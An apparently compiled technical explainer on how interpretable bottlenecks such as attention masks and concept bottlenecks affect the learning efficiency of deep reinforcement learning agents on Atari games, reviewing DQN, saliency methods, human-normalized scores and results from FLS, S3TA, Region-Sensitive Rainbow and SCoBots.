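# What interpretable bottlenecks cost a deep reinforcement learning agent in learning efficiency, and how to measure it on Atari

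## Readable encodings, learning speed and the Atari test

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The agent, meaning the network and its learning rule, receives an observation, picks an action, collects a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to earn more reward in future. When the observation is an image, the agent has to learn which parts matter, and the features it learns usually mean little to a person who inspects them. Some researchers therefore build in an interpretable bottleneck, a stage that all visual information must pass through in a form meant for people to read. It may be an attention mask, which assigns weights to screen locations, or a list of named objects with their positions. The bottleneck restricts how the network can represent the screen, so it may change how quickly the agent learns. Much of the evidence on this comes from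 Atari 2600 video games, a standard test for agents that learn from images.

### How an agent turns a screen into an action

The usual design goes back to the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They converted each screen image to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four images so that the input included information about motion. The stack passes through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, and the second has 32 filters of 4 by 4 that move two positions at a time. Another layer of 256 units combines the responses from all locations. The encoder is everything up to this point,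 from pixels to features.

After the encoder comes a head. In DQN the head has one output for each action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each output estimates a value: the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a share of random moves for exploration. After an action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the learning rule pushes the estimate Q(s, a) towards

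r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The error in the estimate then flows back through the head into the encoder and changes the filters. Nobody labels the ball or the enemies. The only teaching signal is the change in the game score, which Mnih and colleagues reduced to plus one, zero or minus one.

Other agents have a policy head, which directly outputs a probability for each action. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used "actor-critic" agents, in which one network outputs both a policy and a value function. The value function estimates the future reward expected from the current state. The two outputs share an encoder, so a constraint on the encoder affects both.

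The geometry of the network is one reason its features are hard to read. In the 2013 DQN, each position in the second convolutional layer draws on a patch of 20 by 20 input pixels, and neighbouring patches start only 8 pixels apart. Each pixel that isn't near the border therefore feeds into four to nine positions. The next layer has 256 units, each of which combines all 81 positions, so a large activation in one of them can't be traced to a single place on the screen, let alone to a nameable object.

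Watching the agent play does not make up for this. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on screens with added "hint pixels" that showed which move an expert agent would make, and control agents on screens with random added pixels. Both kinds learned by copying the expert, which is easier than learning from reward. All the agents reached human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by their behaviour. When 31 students judged videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 48.4% picked the agent that relied on hints as the more robust and 35.5% picked the control. With maps of what influenced each agent laid over the videos, 25.8% picked the agent that relied on hints and 58.1% picked the control.

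### Explanations after training and explanations built in

Those maps came from agents that had already finished training. Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small region of the current frame, ran the network again, and took half the squared difference between the old and new action scores as the region's importance. They repeated this across the screen to produce a saliency map. The method needs extra computation but doesn't change the network's weights, so it cannot slow learning. A surrogate, a second and simpler policy that imitates the opaque one, cannot slow the original's learning either, because the original has already been trained. The surrogate may play worse than the original, however. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts surrogates with policies that are understandable by their form.

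Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, call explanations of this kind post-hoc and contrast them with built-in saliency, which comes from a construction inside the model. A built-in construction is part of training from the first frame. A network can compute a map in a side branch that leaves its features unchanged, so a built-in construction need not be a bottleneck. In a bottleneck, information can reach the policy only through the readable form. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, for example, place a "Human-Understandable Encoding" with a single attention mask before the ordinary convolutional layers. In a concept bottleneck, the choice of action depends on units that stand for named things. This gives the reader some assurance that the policy used the readable form, but it also means the agent has to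 learn through that form.

### Two opposed expectations

Many researchers expect interpretability to reduce an agent's performance. Nikulin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that built-in interpretability often significantly reduces reward. Pham and Cangelosi describe a "dilemma between interpretability and performance", in which the convolutions that keep locations exact also train less efficiently.

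The expectation rests on two concerns. The first is that the encoding may lose information the agent needs. A mask that gives a location almost no weight hides whatever is there, and a list of objects leaves out anything its designer did not name. The second is that training may go badly even when all the needed information gets through, because the constraint distorts the signal that updates the encoder.

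Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, offer evidence on both, though their bottleneck is not a readable one. They multiplied the encoder's features by a fixed matrix with perpendicular columns of unit length, so that only k numbers reached the heads. They prove that if the best possible value function is a linear function of the features with rank r, then any k of at least r loses nothing, and training proceeds exactly as if the network had been built k numbers wide. In experiments that included Atari, performance typically matched the unconstrained agent's once k passed a small threshold that varied with the task. Narrowness by itself therefore seems to do little harm to performance. But in a simulated humanoid robot with k = 8, a fixed random matrix without perpendicular columns made the features grow out of control and lowered the returns. Both matrices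 passed on eight numbers, so the problem was optimization. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to readable bottlenecks, because a mask or an object list keeps some features and drops the rest, whereas a projection blends them all.

A bottleneck could also speed up learning. Most of the screen is irrelevant, and an agent without guidance spends experience finding that out, so a constraint that removes distractions could save some of that experience. In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) gave robot-arm agents a mask in the shape of a single blurred ellipse, described by five numbers, and reported up to 2.52 times better sample efficiency. This gain came from combining the mask with a second training signal, which taught it to separate situations that looked alike but ended differently. In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026)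 cropped a robot's view to regions of interest. With 100 demonstrations per task, average success was 62.6%, compared with 42.6% for the strongest comparable method. Their robots learned by imitating demonstrations, and the regions came from a large vision model trained beforehand. Neither result shows that a mask speeds up an Atari agent that has only the score to learn from.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows ordinary agents through training on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Under every learning algorithm compared, attention shifted early from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before performance noticeably improved. A mask that sped up this shift would presumably help at the start of training but might make no measurable difference by the end.

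### The Arcade Learning Environment and the counting of experience

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connects an Atari 2600 emulator to a common interface for learning agents. The agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in score as its reward. The games differ widely, and their makers had no stake in any research method, so the tasks were not built to favour one agent design. A researcher can use the same architecture and settings for every game but has to train a new network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a DQN network trained on one game could not play another well.

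Experience is measured in frames or agent steps. A frame is one screen image, and the console shows 60 a second. An agent step is one decision, and the environment usually repeats the chosen action for four frames. The table converts between the two units.

| Frames | Agent steps, at four frames each | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 100,000 | 1.9 hours |
| 10 million | 2.5 million | 1.9 days |
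| 50 million | 12.5 million | 9.6 days |
| 200 million | 50 million | 38.6 days |

The first row is the budget of Atari 100k, a test of learning from little data, and the last row has long been the usual budget for full training. Confusing frames with decisions produces a fourfold error. Pham and Cangelosi trained for 50 million frames, while Nikulin and colleagues capped training at 50 million environment steps. If each of those steps is a decision held for four frames, Nikulin and colleagues' budget is four times as large.

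A learning curve plots score against experience. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that a score taken only after training doesn't show how quickly the agent learned. They recommend reporting results at several points during training, and report their own at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. On Freeway, a game about crossing a road, an older, linear learning method averaged 28.7 points at 10 million frames, 31.8 at 50 million and 31.8 again at 200 million. On Asterix, the same method scored 2,088 at 10 million frames and 4,395 at 200 million, and was still improving. Two agents could have the same final score of 31.8 on Freeway even if one reached it after 5 million frames and the other after 50 million.

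Those two agents differ in sample efficiency, which is how much interaction with the game an agent needs to reach a given level of play. Sample efficiency is distinct from computing time. DQN stores past experience and can use each piece in many weight updates, which takes more computation but reduces the amount of play needed. Similarly, a bottleneck could slow every update without requiring extra frames, or it could run fast but need twice as many frames. Someone who trains in an emulator may care more about computing time, while someone whose agent learns on a physical robot will care about the amount of interaction.

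### Putting scores on one scale

Game scores have no common unit, so researchers convert them to a human-normalized score, or HNS:

HNS = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0% and a reference human scores 100%. *An Entropy Regularization Free Mechanism for Policy-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists scores for Rainbow, an improved descendant of DQN. On Alien, random play earns 227.8 points, the human 7,127.8 and Rainbow 9,491.7, so Rainbow's normalized score is 100 × (9,491.7 − 227.8) / (7,127.8 − 227.8) = 134.26%. Rainbow scores 4.27% on Asteroids and 5,160.67% on Asterix.

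The human score in the formula is a fixed constant for each game, not a measure of human ability. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the reference scores as a professional's, while *Atari-5* (2022), a paper on choosing a small representative set of games, attributes the same values to an average human. The reference score for Asterix is 8,503.3 points. A beginner tested by Bellemare and colleagues in 2012 scored 620 on the same game, though in episodes of at most five minutes.

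### What has to be measured

How much a bottleneck lowers an agent's score varies from game to game, so testing on one game is not enough. Nikulin and colleagues compared a standard network with DAQN, an agent that passes its features through an attention mask, training each five times on each of six games. On Breakout, the standard network scored 618 and DAQN 601, which are indistinguishable given standard deviations of about 200. On BeamRider, a shooting game, the standard network scored 6,949 and DAQN 701. On the other four games, DAQN kept between 54% and 76% of the standard network's score.

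Other kinds of readable agent also perform unevenly across tasks. Bellemare and colleagues tested a hand-built encoding that detected objects and passed on their class, position and velocity. It scored 12 on Boxing, where a plain encoding of screen colours scored −3, but 70 on Zaxxon, where the plain encoding scored 1,392. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), a decision tree gave the best trade-off between readability and performance on Pong, and a neural network gave the best on LunarLander, a simple landing task.

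Normalizing puts games on a common scale, but it can make noise in one game look larger than a collapse in another. With the reference scores in *Atari-5*, the 17-point difference between the two agents on Breakout, which is noise, amounts to 59 percentage points of HNS, while the collapse on BeamRider amounts to 38.

Some of DAQN's loss may also come from how it sums features rather than from its mask. After applying the mask, DAQN adds up the features over all locations, which discards their positions and leaves it with 7.8% as many parameters as the standard network. When Nikulin and colleagues added the same summing step to their own attention agent, its BeamRider score fell from 6,634 to 3,356. The way agents choose moves during testing can also distort a comparison. *Prism* (2026) reports no measurable "interpretability cost" from a concept bottleneck in the board game Go. One of its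 agents appeared to play better with the bottleneck than without, probably because the version without it still made random exploratory moves during the test.

The interpretability cost is the loss in score or sample efficiency that the bottleneck causes when everything else is held equal. For a game g and an amount of experience n, in frames, it can be written as

cost(g, n) = HNS of the agent without the bottleneck − HNS of the agent with it,

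where each HNS is an average over repeated training runs. A negative value means that the bottleneck helped. The cost in sample efficiency comes from reading the same two learning curves sideways: if the plain agent reaches 50% HNS after 10 million frames and the other after 15 million, the bottleneck costs half as much experience again at that level of play. Either way, the quantity to measure is the difference between two agents that are alike in everything except the bottleneck, on each of many games and at amounts of experience fixed in advance.

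## Attention masks as bottlenecks: how they are built and where they can slow learning

How much an attention mask slows the agent's learning depends on how the network divides the screen into locations, how it scales their weights and what it does with the weighted features. Pham and Cangelosi's Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE) differs from the usual encoder in all three respects, so it is a good place to begin.

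### From the screen to the mask

The IFE has two parts. The Human-Understandable Encoding (HUE) produces the mask that people read, and the Agent-Friendly Encoding (AFE) then turns the masked features into a form that suits the head.

The HUE starts with non-overlapping convolutions. Their filters move by exactly their own width, so each pixel belongs to a single patch. For example, suppose the screen is 84 × 84 pixels, the first layer has 3 × 3 filters and the second has 2 × 2 filters. The first layer then has 84 / 3 = 28 positions along each side, and the second has 28 / 2 = 14. This gives a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 locations, each of which draws on its own square of 6 × 6 pixels. The convolutions produce a list of feature values, zᵢ, for each location i.

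Two fully connected layers, the same two for every location, turn each zᵢ into a single score eᵢ. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ),

where the sum runs over all 196 locations. The weights are positive and add up to one. The HUE multiplies every zᵢ by its αᵢ and puts the products back in their places on the grid. To show the mask to a person, Pham and Cangelosi enlarge the grid of weights to the size of the screen and lay it over a darkened image of the game.

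The AFE consists of ordinary overlapping convolutions, and its design can vary. In their main agent, a variant of Rainbow, Pham and Cangelosi use a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, two residual blocks, which add their input to their output, and a second pooling layer. Another agent uses two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and an LSTM, which carries memory between steps. The mask learns from the same error signal as the rest of the network.

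The score eᵢ depends on zᵢ alone, so the mask gives two patches the same weight if their pixels match in all four input frames, wherever the patches are. In Breakout, the mask can score a falling ball higher than a rising one because the four frames contain the motion, but it cannot score the ball higher for being close to the paddle unless both are in the same patch. The AFE can still compute such relations later, since the features keep their places on the grid.

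### Why enlarged masks miss their objects

Pham and Cangelosi removed the overlap because of how people usually draw a mask. Suppose a filter of width L moves S pixels at a time across a screen of width W. Feature number m, counting from zero, then draws on the L pixels that start at mS. Enlarging the mask to the screen divides the width equally among the features, so each one gets a cell of S / (1 + (S − L)/W) pixels, which is in general neither the position nor the width of the window the feature came from. For a pixel l places into the window, the distance between its true position and its drawn position is

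D = mS · (1 − 1/(1 + (S − L)/W)) + l · (1 − (S/L) · 1/(1 + (S − L)/W)).

The first layer of DQN has L = 8, S = 4 and W = 84, so 1 + (S − L)/W is 80/84, its reciprocal is 1.05, and the formula reduces to D = −0.2m + 0.475l. A direct count gives the same result. The layer has 20 positions across the screen, so the windows start 4 pixels apart while the drawn cells are 84 / 20 = 4.2 pixels wide. The middle of the leftmost window appears 1.9 pixels too far left, and the middle of the rightmost window appears 1.9 pixels too far right. When S equals L, both brackets are zero, so the displacement is zero everywhere. The formula is therefore correct if the layer adds no padding around the screen.

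An error of 1.9 pixels hardly matters, but most masks come after several layers. The formula also works for a stack of layers if L and S describe the whole stack. The common three-layer encoder has filters of width 8, 4 and 3, with strides of 4, 2 and 1. Each final feature draws on a window of 36 by 36 pixels, and adjacent windows start 8 pixels apart. This gives D = −4m + 0.667l, so the middle of an outermost window is 12 pixels out of place, a seventh of the screen's width.

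Two other methods put the mask in the right place without changing the encoder. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, found that enlarging their 7 by 7 mask located objects very inaccurately. They instead took the highest score on the grid and highlighted the pixels that affected it most. Nikulin and colleagues drew the whole window behind each feature, with a brightness that matched the feature's weight. Pham and Cangelosi's statement that displacement is "unavoidable" with ordinary convolutions therefore holds only when the mask is simply enlarged.

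Drawing the map better does not remove the second problem they describe. Where windows overlap, one object activates several features, and the map smears the object over all of them. Windows 36 pixels wide overlap heavily on an 84-pixel screen. The HUE's non-overlapping patches prevent this smearing and make the map sharper. The remaining question is what the agent gives up in exchange.

### What non-overlapping convolutions lose

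In a convolution, parameter sharing means that a layer applies the same filter weights at every location, whether or not the windows overlap. In the worked example, a 3 by 3 filter over four frames has 36 weights, and the layer uses those 36 at all 784 positions. Without sharing, it would need 784 × 36 = 28,224 weights for that one feature. Pham and Cangelosi expect a loss in learning performance and attribute it to a loss of "parameter sharing", which they aim to restore with the overlapping layers of the AFE. This explanation does not fit the definition, because layers without overlap also share their weights.

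Such layers lose the overlap between windows, and a more likely source of trouble is that patch borders cut through objects. An object 2 pixels wide fits inside a 6-pixel patch at five of the six possible offsets. In two dimensions, a 2 by 2 pixel ball therefore stays whole at 25 of 36 offsets and is cut at the other 11, or 31%. A 4 by 4 pixel object is cut at 75% of offsets. In the first layer of DQN, where windows overlap, any object up to 5 pixels wide falls entirely inside at least one window.

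Splitting an object across patches gives the network more to learn. As a ball crosses the screen, it may appear whole in one frame, in two halves in another and in four pieces in a third, and the filters have to respond to all of these versions. The mask also weights each fragment without access to the neighbouring patches. The AFE's overlapping filters can rejoin the fragments, but only after the mask has scaled each one. This argument is based on geometry rather than an experiment, and the size of the effect is unknown.

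In Pham and Cangelosi's 57-game comparison, the agent with only the HUE scored worse than the one with the full IFE. This result fits their explanation and the cut-objects explanation equally well. The lower score could also come from having a shallower network, since removing the AFE removes residual blocks. A cleaner test would keep the AFE and the mask and change only the overlap in the first layers.

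### What softmax does to the size of the features

Early in training, the scores may all be nearly equal. Each weight is then about 1/196, or 0.005, so the AFE receives features roughly 200 times smaller than those the convolutions produced. This effect is also calculated from the equations, not measured. The average weight stays at 1/196 throughout training, however sharp the mask becomes, because the weights sum to one.

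The same factor, αᵢ, also scales down the gradient that reaches zᵢ through the product. The gradient through the score is similarly weak, because a small change in eᵢ changes αᵢ by only αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) times as much, a factor that is again about 0.005 for a uniform mask. When a location's weight is close to zero, both gradients nearly vanish, so the agent may be slow to learn that something there has started to matter. Updates driven by other locations can still raise that weight, because all locations share the filters and the scoring layers.

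How much this slows learning depends on the rest of the agent. Pham and Cangelosi use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. This offsets a uniform shrinkage of the gradients as long as they stay well above the small constant in Adam's denominator. Adam does not restore the balance inside the AFE, where the part of the signal that depends on the image shrinks while the learned constants added by each layer keep their full size. Multiplying the mask by 196 would be a simple remedy, since equal scores would then leave the features unchanged.

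Even with that correction, softmax makes each location's weight depend on the scores of all the others. If the mask divides its weight equally among k locations, each gets 1/k. A lone enemy could have a weight of 1, while ten enemies would have 0.1 each, so the size of the "enemy" feature would depend on what else is on the screen. Softmax also does not force the mask to be selective, although Pham and Cangelosi chose it to make the model pick out only the important features. The model can still give every location the same score, which produces a uniform mask.

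Nikulin and colleagues tested normalization directly. Their Free Lunch Saliency (FLS) module computes a mask from the output of the common three-layer encoder. It replaces softmax with SoftPlus, log(1 + exp(x)), which turns each score into a positive weight independently of the other locations. They trained all their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much one update can change the policy. They used the same games as for DAQN, with the same five runs per game and cap of 50 million steps, and each trained agent then played 8,192 test episodes. The table gives the average scores. "Normalized" means that they divided the mask by its sum, and "summed" means that they added up the masked features over the screen.

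| Game | Standard network | FLS | FLS, normalized | FLS, summed | Dense FLS, summed | Region-Sensitive module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 6,584 | 3,356 | 866 | 583 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 598 | 520 | 532 | 605 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 4,524 | 1,917 | 2,114 | 3,851 |
| MsPacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 3,409 | 4,317 | 4,977 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,161 | 1,150 | 1,368 | 1,670 |
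| SpaceInvaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 11,206 | 1,847 | 1,549 | 2,562 |

The unnormalized mask did no visible harm. FLS scored within 5% of the standard network on BeamRider and Breakout and higher on the other four games. But the higher scores are weak evidence that the mask helps. On SpaceInvaders, the standard deviation was 13,230 around an average of 9,359. The published deviations also combine variation between episodes and between training runs, so we can't tell from them how much the average might change with five new runs. FLS also has 8.9% more parameters than the standard network, which could account for some of the difference.

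Normalizing the mask cut the score on Seaquest from 2,440 to 1,161 and on MsPacman from 5,421 to 3,409. Dividing by the sum adds and removes no parameters, so the number of parameters does not confound the comparison. Scores on BeamRider and Breakout barely changed, and the rise on SpaceInvaders was within that game's very large noise. On a 7 by 7 grid, normalization lowers the average weight to 1/49 in every game, so shrinkage alone does not readily explain why only some scores fell. Competition between locations might explain the drop on Seaquest, where the player has to watch enemies and an oxygen gauge at the same time, but SpaceInvaders also has many objects and its score did not fall.

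In another test, Nikulin and colleagues replaced SoftPlus, which gives a weight of 0.69 when all scores are zero, with a version that gives exactly 1. Performance did not change significantly. But this changes the scale by a factor of only 1.4, so the result is little evidence of how a factor of 49 or 196 would affect performance.

Masking early, as the HUE does, did not lower scores in this setting. With the FLS module after the first convolutional layer, the agent scored 7,468 on BeamRider and 2,181 on Seaquest, both higher than the standard network's scores. The maps were less coherent than those from the later position, even though each weight covered a smaller window. So if the IFE loses efficiency, the early position of its mask is a less likely cause than the missing overlap or the softmax.

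### Adding up the features over the screen

The IFE and FLS leave the masked features in place. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built a much tighter bottleneck, which Pham and Cangelosi call S3TA. Its encoder turns a colour screen into a 27 by 20 grid with 128 features at each location. The network splits these features into 8 "keys", which determine the weights, and 120 "values", which carry the content. It attaches 64 fixed numbers to both the keys and the values to encode the location through waves of different frequencies.

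An LSTM then produces four queries, one per attention head, each a list of 72 numbers. For each query, the network scores every location by taking the dot product of the query and the key there. A softmax over all 540 locations turns the scores into weights, which form the attention map. The network multiplies the values at each location by that location's weight and sums the results over the whole screen, which leaves one answer of 184 numbers. The policy therefore receives 4 × 184 = 736 numbers about the screen, compared with 540 × 184 = 99,360 before the sum.

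In this design, the answer keeps the scale of the values because it is a weighted average: the softmax weights add up to one, and the network sums the weighted values. The IFE uses the same softmax but leaves out the sum, which gives rise to the factor of 1/196.

The queries depend on the LSTM's state at the previous step, not on the current screen. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention, because what the agent remembers determines what it looks for. For comparison, they trained two other versions on seven games for two billion steps. One used fixed queries, and the other weighted each location by the size of its key. The median human-normalized score was 541.1% with top-down queries, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% with weights based on key size. The top-down version scored highest on every game except Seaquest. The masks of the IFE and FLS also depend only on the incoming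 images, so they resemble the two weaker versions. However, the IFE and FLS preserve the layout of the screen, so a bad weight probably does less harm.

Mott and colleagues also compared S3TA on all 57 games with two agents that had no attention bottleneck. One was a feedforward network without memory, and the other had an LSTM.

| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 284.5% | 1,479.5% |
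| With LSTM | 45.0% | 1,222.0% |
| S3TA | 407.1% | 1,649.0% |

These figures suggest that the bottleneck helped, but the scores for individual games are far more mixed. S3TA beat the feedforward agent on 26 games, lost on 26 and tied on 5. It scored 546.5% on Seaquest to the feedforward agent's 8.5%, but 0.7% to 307.4% on Tennis and 12.3% to 5,885.2% on Chopper Command. S3TA stayed below 10% of human level on 11 games and the feedforward agent on 6.

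The table also does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because both comparison agents have a deeper, residual encoder, while S3TA has a shallower one with its own memory. The agent with an LSTM is closer to S3TA in design, but it stayed below 10% on 20 games, including Pong, which suggests that its training failed for reasons unrelated to attention. The results do show that an agent can reach high scores on many games through four small summaries of the screen, but they are final scores, so they are less informative about sample efficiency.

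A soft mask restricts the agent only if low weights suppress information. Later layers could amplify a feature that the mask has multiplied by 0.01. Mott and colleagues tested this in trained agents by setting every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero. Performance did not drop on the four games they tried, so those agents were relying on the regions with higher weights.

Pham and Cangelosi show examples in which S3TA's maps lie beside the objects and attribute the shift to the displacement problem, but their formula does not cover S3TA's encoder. Producing a 27 by 20 grid from a 210 by 160 screen requires padding, and if the padding is equal on both sides, each window is centred horizontally on its drawn cell. The shifts could come from other features of the design, such as drawing each 20-pixel-wide window as a cell 8 pixels wide, or the encoder's memory layer, which passes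 information between neighbouring cells at every step.

Nikulin and colleagues' results suggest that summing can lower scores when nothing compensates for it. Summing the masked features over the screen reduced the FLS score on all six games, including from 5,094 to 1,917 on Enduro. They suspect the drop came from losing position information, such as where the ball and paddle are in Breakout, and their agent had no location codes like those in S3TA. But as with DAQN, summing also shrank the network, in this case from 1,836,710 parameters to 263,846, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

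The same uncertainty affects their Dense version, whose encoder has smaller windows and gives sharper maps. It scored well below FLS on five of the six games and somewhat below it on MsPacman. The Dense version needed the sum to fit reasonably in a graphics card's memory, so the fairer comparison is with the summed FLS. It did about as well as the summed FLS on five games and much worse only on BeamRider, where it scored 866 against 3,356. Most of the drop in score that came with sharper maps may therefore be due to the summing that memory limits imposed. The HUE avoids that part of the drop because it keeps its features on the grid.

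### One module, opposite results

Yang and colleagues reported higher scores with attention masks than without them. Their agent, Region-Sensitive Rainbow, scales the feature vector at each of the 49 locations to the same length and computes several score maps, two in the agents they illustrate. It normalizes each map, multiplies the features by it and adds the results location by location, which preserves the spatial layout. The agent outscored their own re-run of Rainbow on seven of eight games and tied on Pong. The gains ranged from 2% on Enduro to 555% on SpaceInvaders, and included 51% on BeamRider and 233% on Seaquest.

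The largest of these gains depends on a weak baseline. On SpaceInvaders, Region-Sensitive Rainbow scored 19,670, which is 555% above the 3,001 that Rainbow scored in the paper's re-run but 5% above Rainbow's published score of 18,789. The mask function was also chosen separately for each game. Five games used softmax, while Breakout, Seaquest and SpaceInvaders used a sigmoid, which gives each location an independent weight between 0 and 1. The two largest gains are both on games that used the sigmoid. Plain Rainbow had no equivalent setting to adjust.

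The claim of faster learning is doubtful too. Yang and colleagues report that their agent matched the state of the art with 25% of the training frames, since it trained for 50 million environment steps on most games and the published agents trained for 200 million. But the published agents usually trained for 200 million frames, which is 50 million decisions at four frames per decision. If Yang and colleagues counted decisions as steps, both budgets were the same.

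When Nikulin and colleagues put the Region-Sensitive module into their PPO agent, it no longer outperformed the standard network. On BeamRider it scored 583, compared with 6,949 for the standard network. It matched the standard network on Breakout and Enduro and scored 13% to 34% lower on the other three games. The experiment differed from the original in using PPO instead of Rainbow, with settings chosen for other networks. Still, it shows that a benefit found with one learning algorithm may not carry over to another.

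The table narrows down the possible causes of the collapse on BeamRider. FLS scored 6,584 there with a normalized mask and 6,870 with 1 by 1 filters, the size Yang and colleagues use in their module, so neither feature is harmful on that game by itself. Removing the padding from the Region-Sensitive version raised its score only to 823. One remaining possible cause, which no experiment has isolated, is the step that scales all feature vectors to the same length. This step erases the difference between strong and weak responses, so an empty patch of sky and an enemy ship enter the mask with equal strength.

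### Masks on the pixels, and newer agents

A mask can also act on the screen itself. A weight of zero on a pixel removes it before any layer can use it, so the risk of losing information is greater than with soft weights on features. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of pixels matters. Their mask is post-hoc, because they trained and froze an ordinary agent before training a second network to find the smallest mask that left the agent's actions nearly unchanged.

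They then trained new policies that received only the pixels inside such masks, five times per game. On Enduro these policies averaged 2,755 points, compared with 1,741 for policies using masks from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and 820 for policies using masks based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The order was the same on Seaquest and SpaceInvaders. A poorly chosen mask can thus lower the score by more than two thirds compared with a better one. However, the good masks came from an agent that had already learned the game, and an agent that learns its mask from scratch must play with a poor mask at first.

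Researchers have continued to develop both kinds of mask. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that weight regions from methods that cut the screen into patches and score each patch. It describes a 2020 agent of the second kind, which keeps only the K highest-scoring patches. The survey's definition of attention methods says that they improve learning efficiency, performance and interpretability, but Nikulin and colleagues' experiments do not support this as a general rule. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2024 method that judges a mask by comparing the reward the policy earns from the original state with the reward it earns from the masked one.

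A mask on the input can also fail when the screen changes. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) compares three attention agents on Dodgeball and Maze, in situations from training and in new ones. In the Dodgeball training example, the agent with a mask on its input concentrated on the area around its own character, though it still relied on some parts of the surrounding structure. In an unseen task it still used that area, but the other information that passed the mask did not appear meaningful. The paper's proposed sparse agent kept to the areas its character was facing. These examples are single screens, and neither game belongs to the Atari set, so they do not measure the cost. They do suggest that an Atari agent may have to relearn a mask that settled early, because it keeps meeting new screens as it improves and reaches later stages of a game.

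## Object and concept bottlenecks: how they are built and which costs they move elsewhere

An attention mask shows which parts of the screen carry weight, but a person still has to work out what is there. A concept bottleneck names it. The design splits the policy into two functions:

c = g(x) and a = f(c).

Here x is the screen, c is a list of numbers with fixed meanings, such as the height of the ball, and a is the action. The function f gets information about the screen only through c. Researchers first used this design to classify images. For example, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes a network that grades arthritis from knee scans. It first estimates the joint spacing and whether bone spurs are present, then grades the disease from those estimates alone.

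Training on the game score alone doesn't ensure that each unit represents its intended concept. An agent could play well with a unit that tracks some blend of ball height and paddle speed. Tying each unit to its concept takes another source of information, such as labelled images, a separately trained object detector or a program that reads the game's memory. Each of these takes extra work, and the training schedule determines how much of it appears in the agent's learning curve. If g is trained first and f is then trained on its outputs, the curve covers only f. If both are trained together, the curve covers both but still leaves out the work of producing labels.

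### From objects to a decision tree

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, which have two bottlenecks in a row. The first is a list of objects with each one's class (ball, enemy, flag), current and previous position, height and width, most common colour, and orientation.

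The second bottleneck is a list of relations, which fixed functions compute from the object list without learning. The relations include the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, the speed and velocity of one object, and the point where one object would meet another's path. A small network with two layers of 64 units then chooses the action, and PPO trains it on the game's reward.

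A network of that size is still hard to read, so the last step replaces it with a decision tree. An algorithm called VIPER trains the tree to imitate the network. In Skiing, for instance, the tree steers right when the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

In SCoBots, only the small network has to learn from the score. An ordinary Atari agent must also learn its visual filters from the score, so SCoBots have much less to learn during that training.

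### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine games for 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual budget, with three random seeds per game. For comparison, they trained "deep" agents, which use PPO with the standard convolutional encoder. They tested each agent every 500,000 frames and kept its best version for the final test. For some SCoBots, called "guided", they removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. The table converts the published average scores to HNS.

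| Game | Deep agent | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23% | 59% | 58% |
| Bowling | 57% | 61% | 83% |
| Boxing | 2,148% | 2,310% | 1,640% |
| Freeway | 114% | 111% | 111% |
| Kangaroo | 25% | 91% | 134% |
| Pong | 105% | 107% | 108% |
| Seaquest | 4% | 5% | 12% |
| Skiing | −46% | −46% | 83% |
| Tennis | 148% | 169% | 154% |

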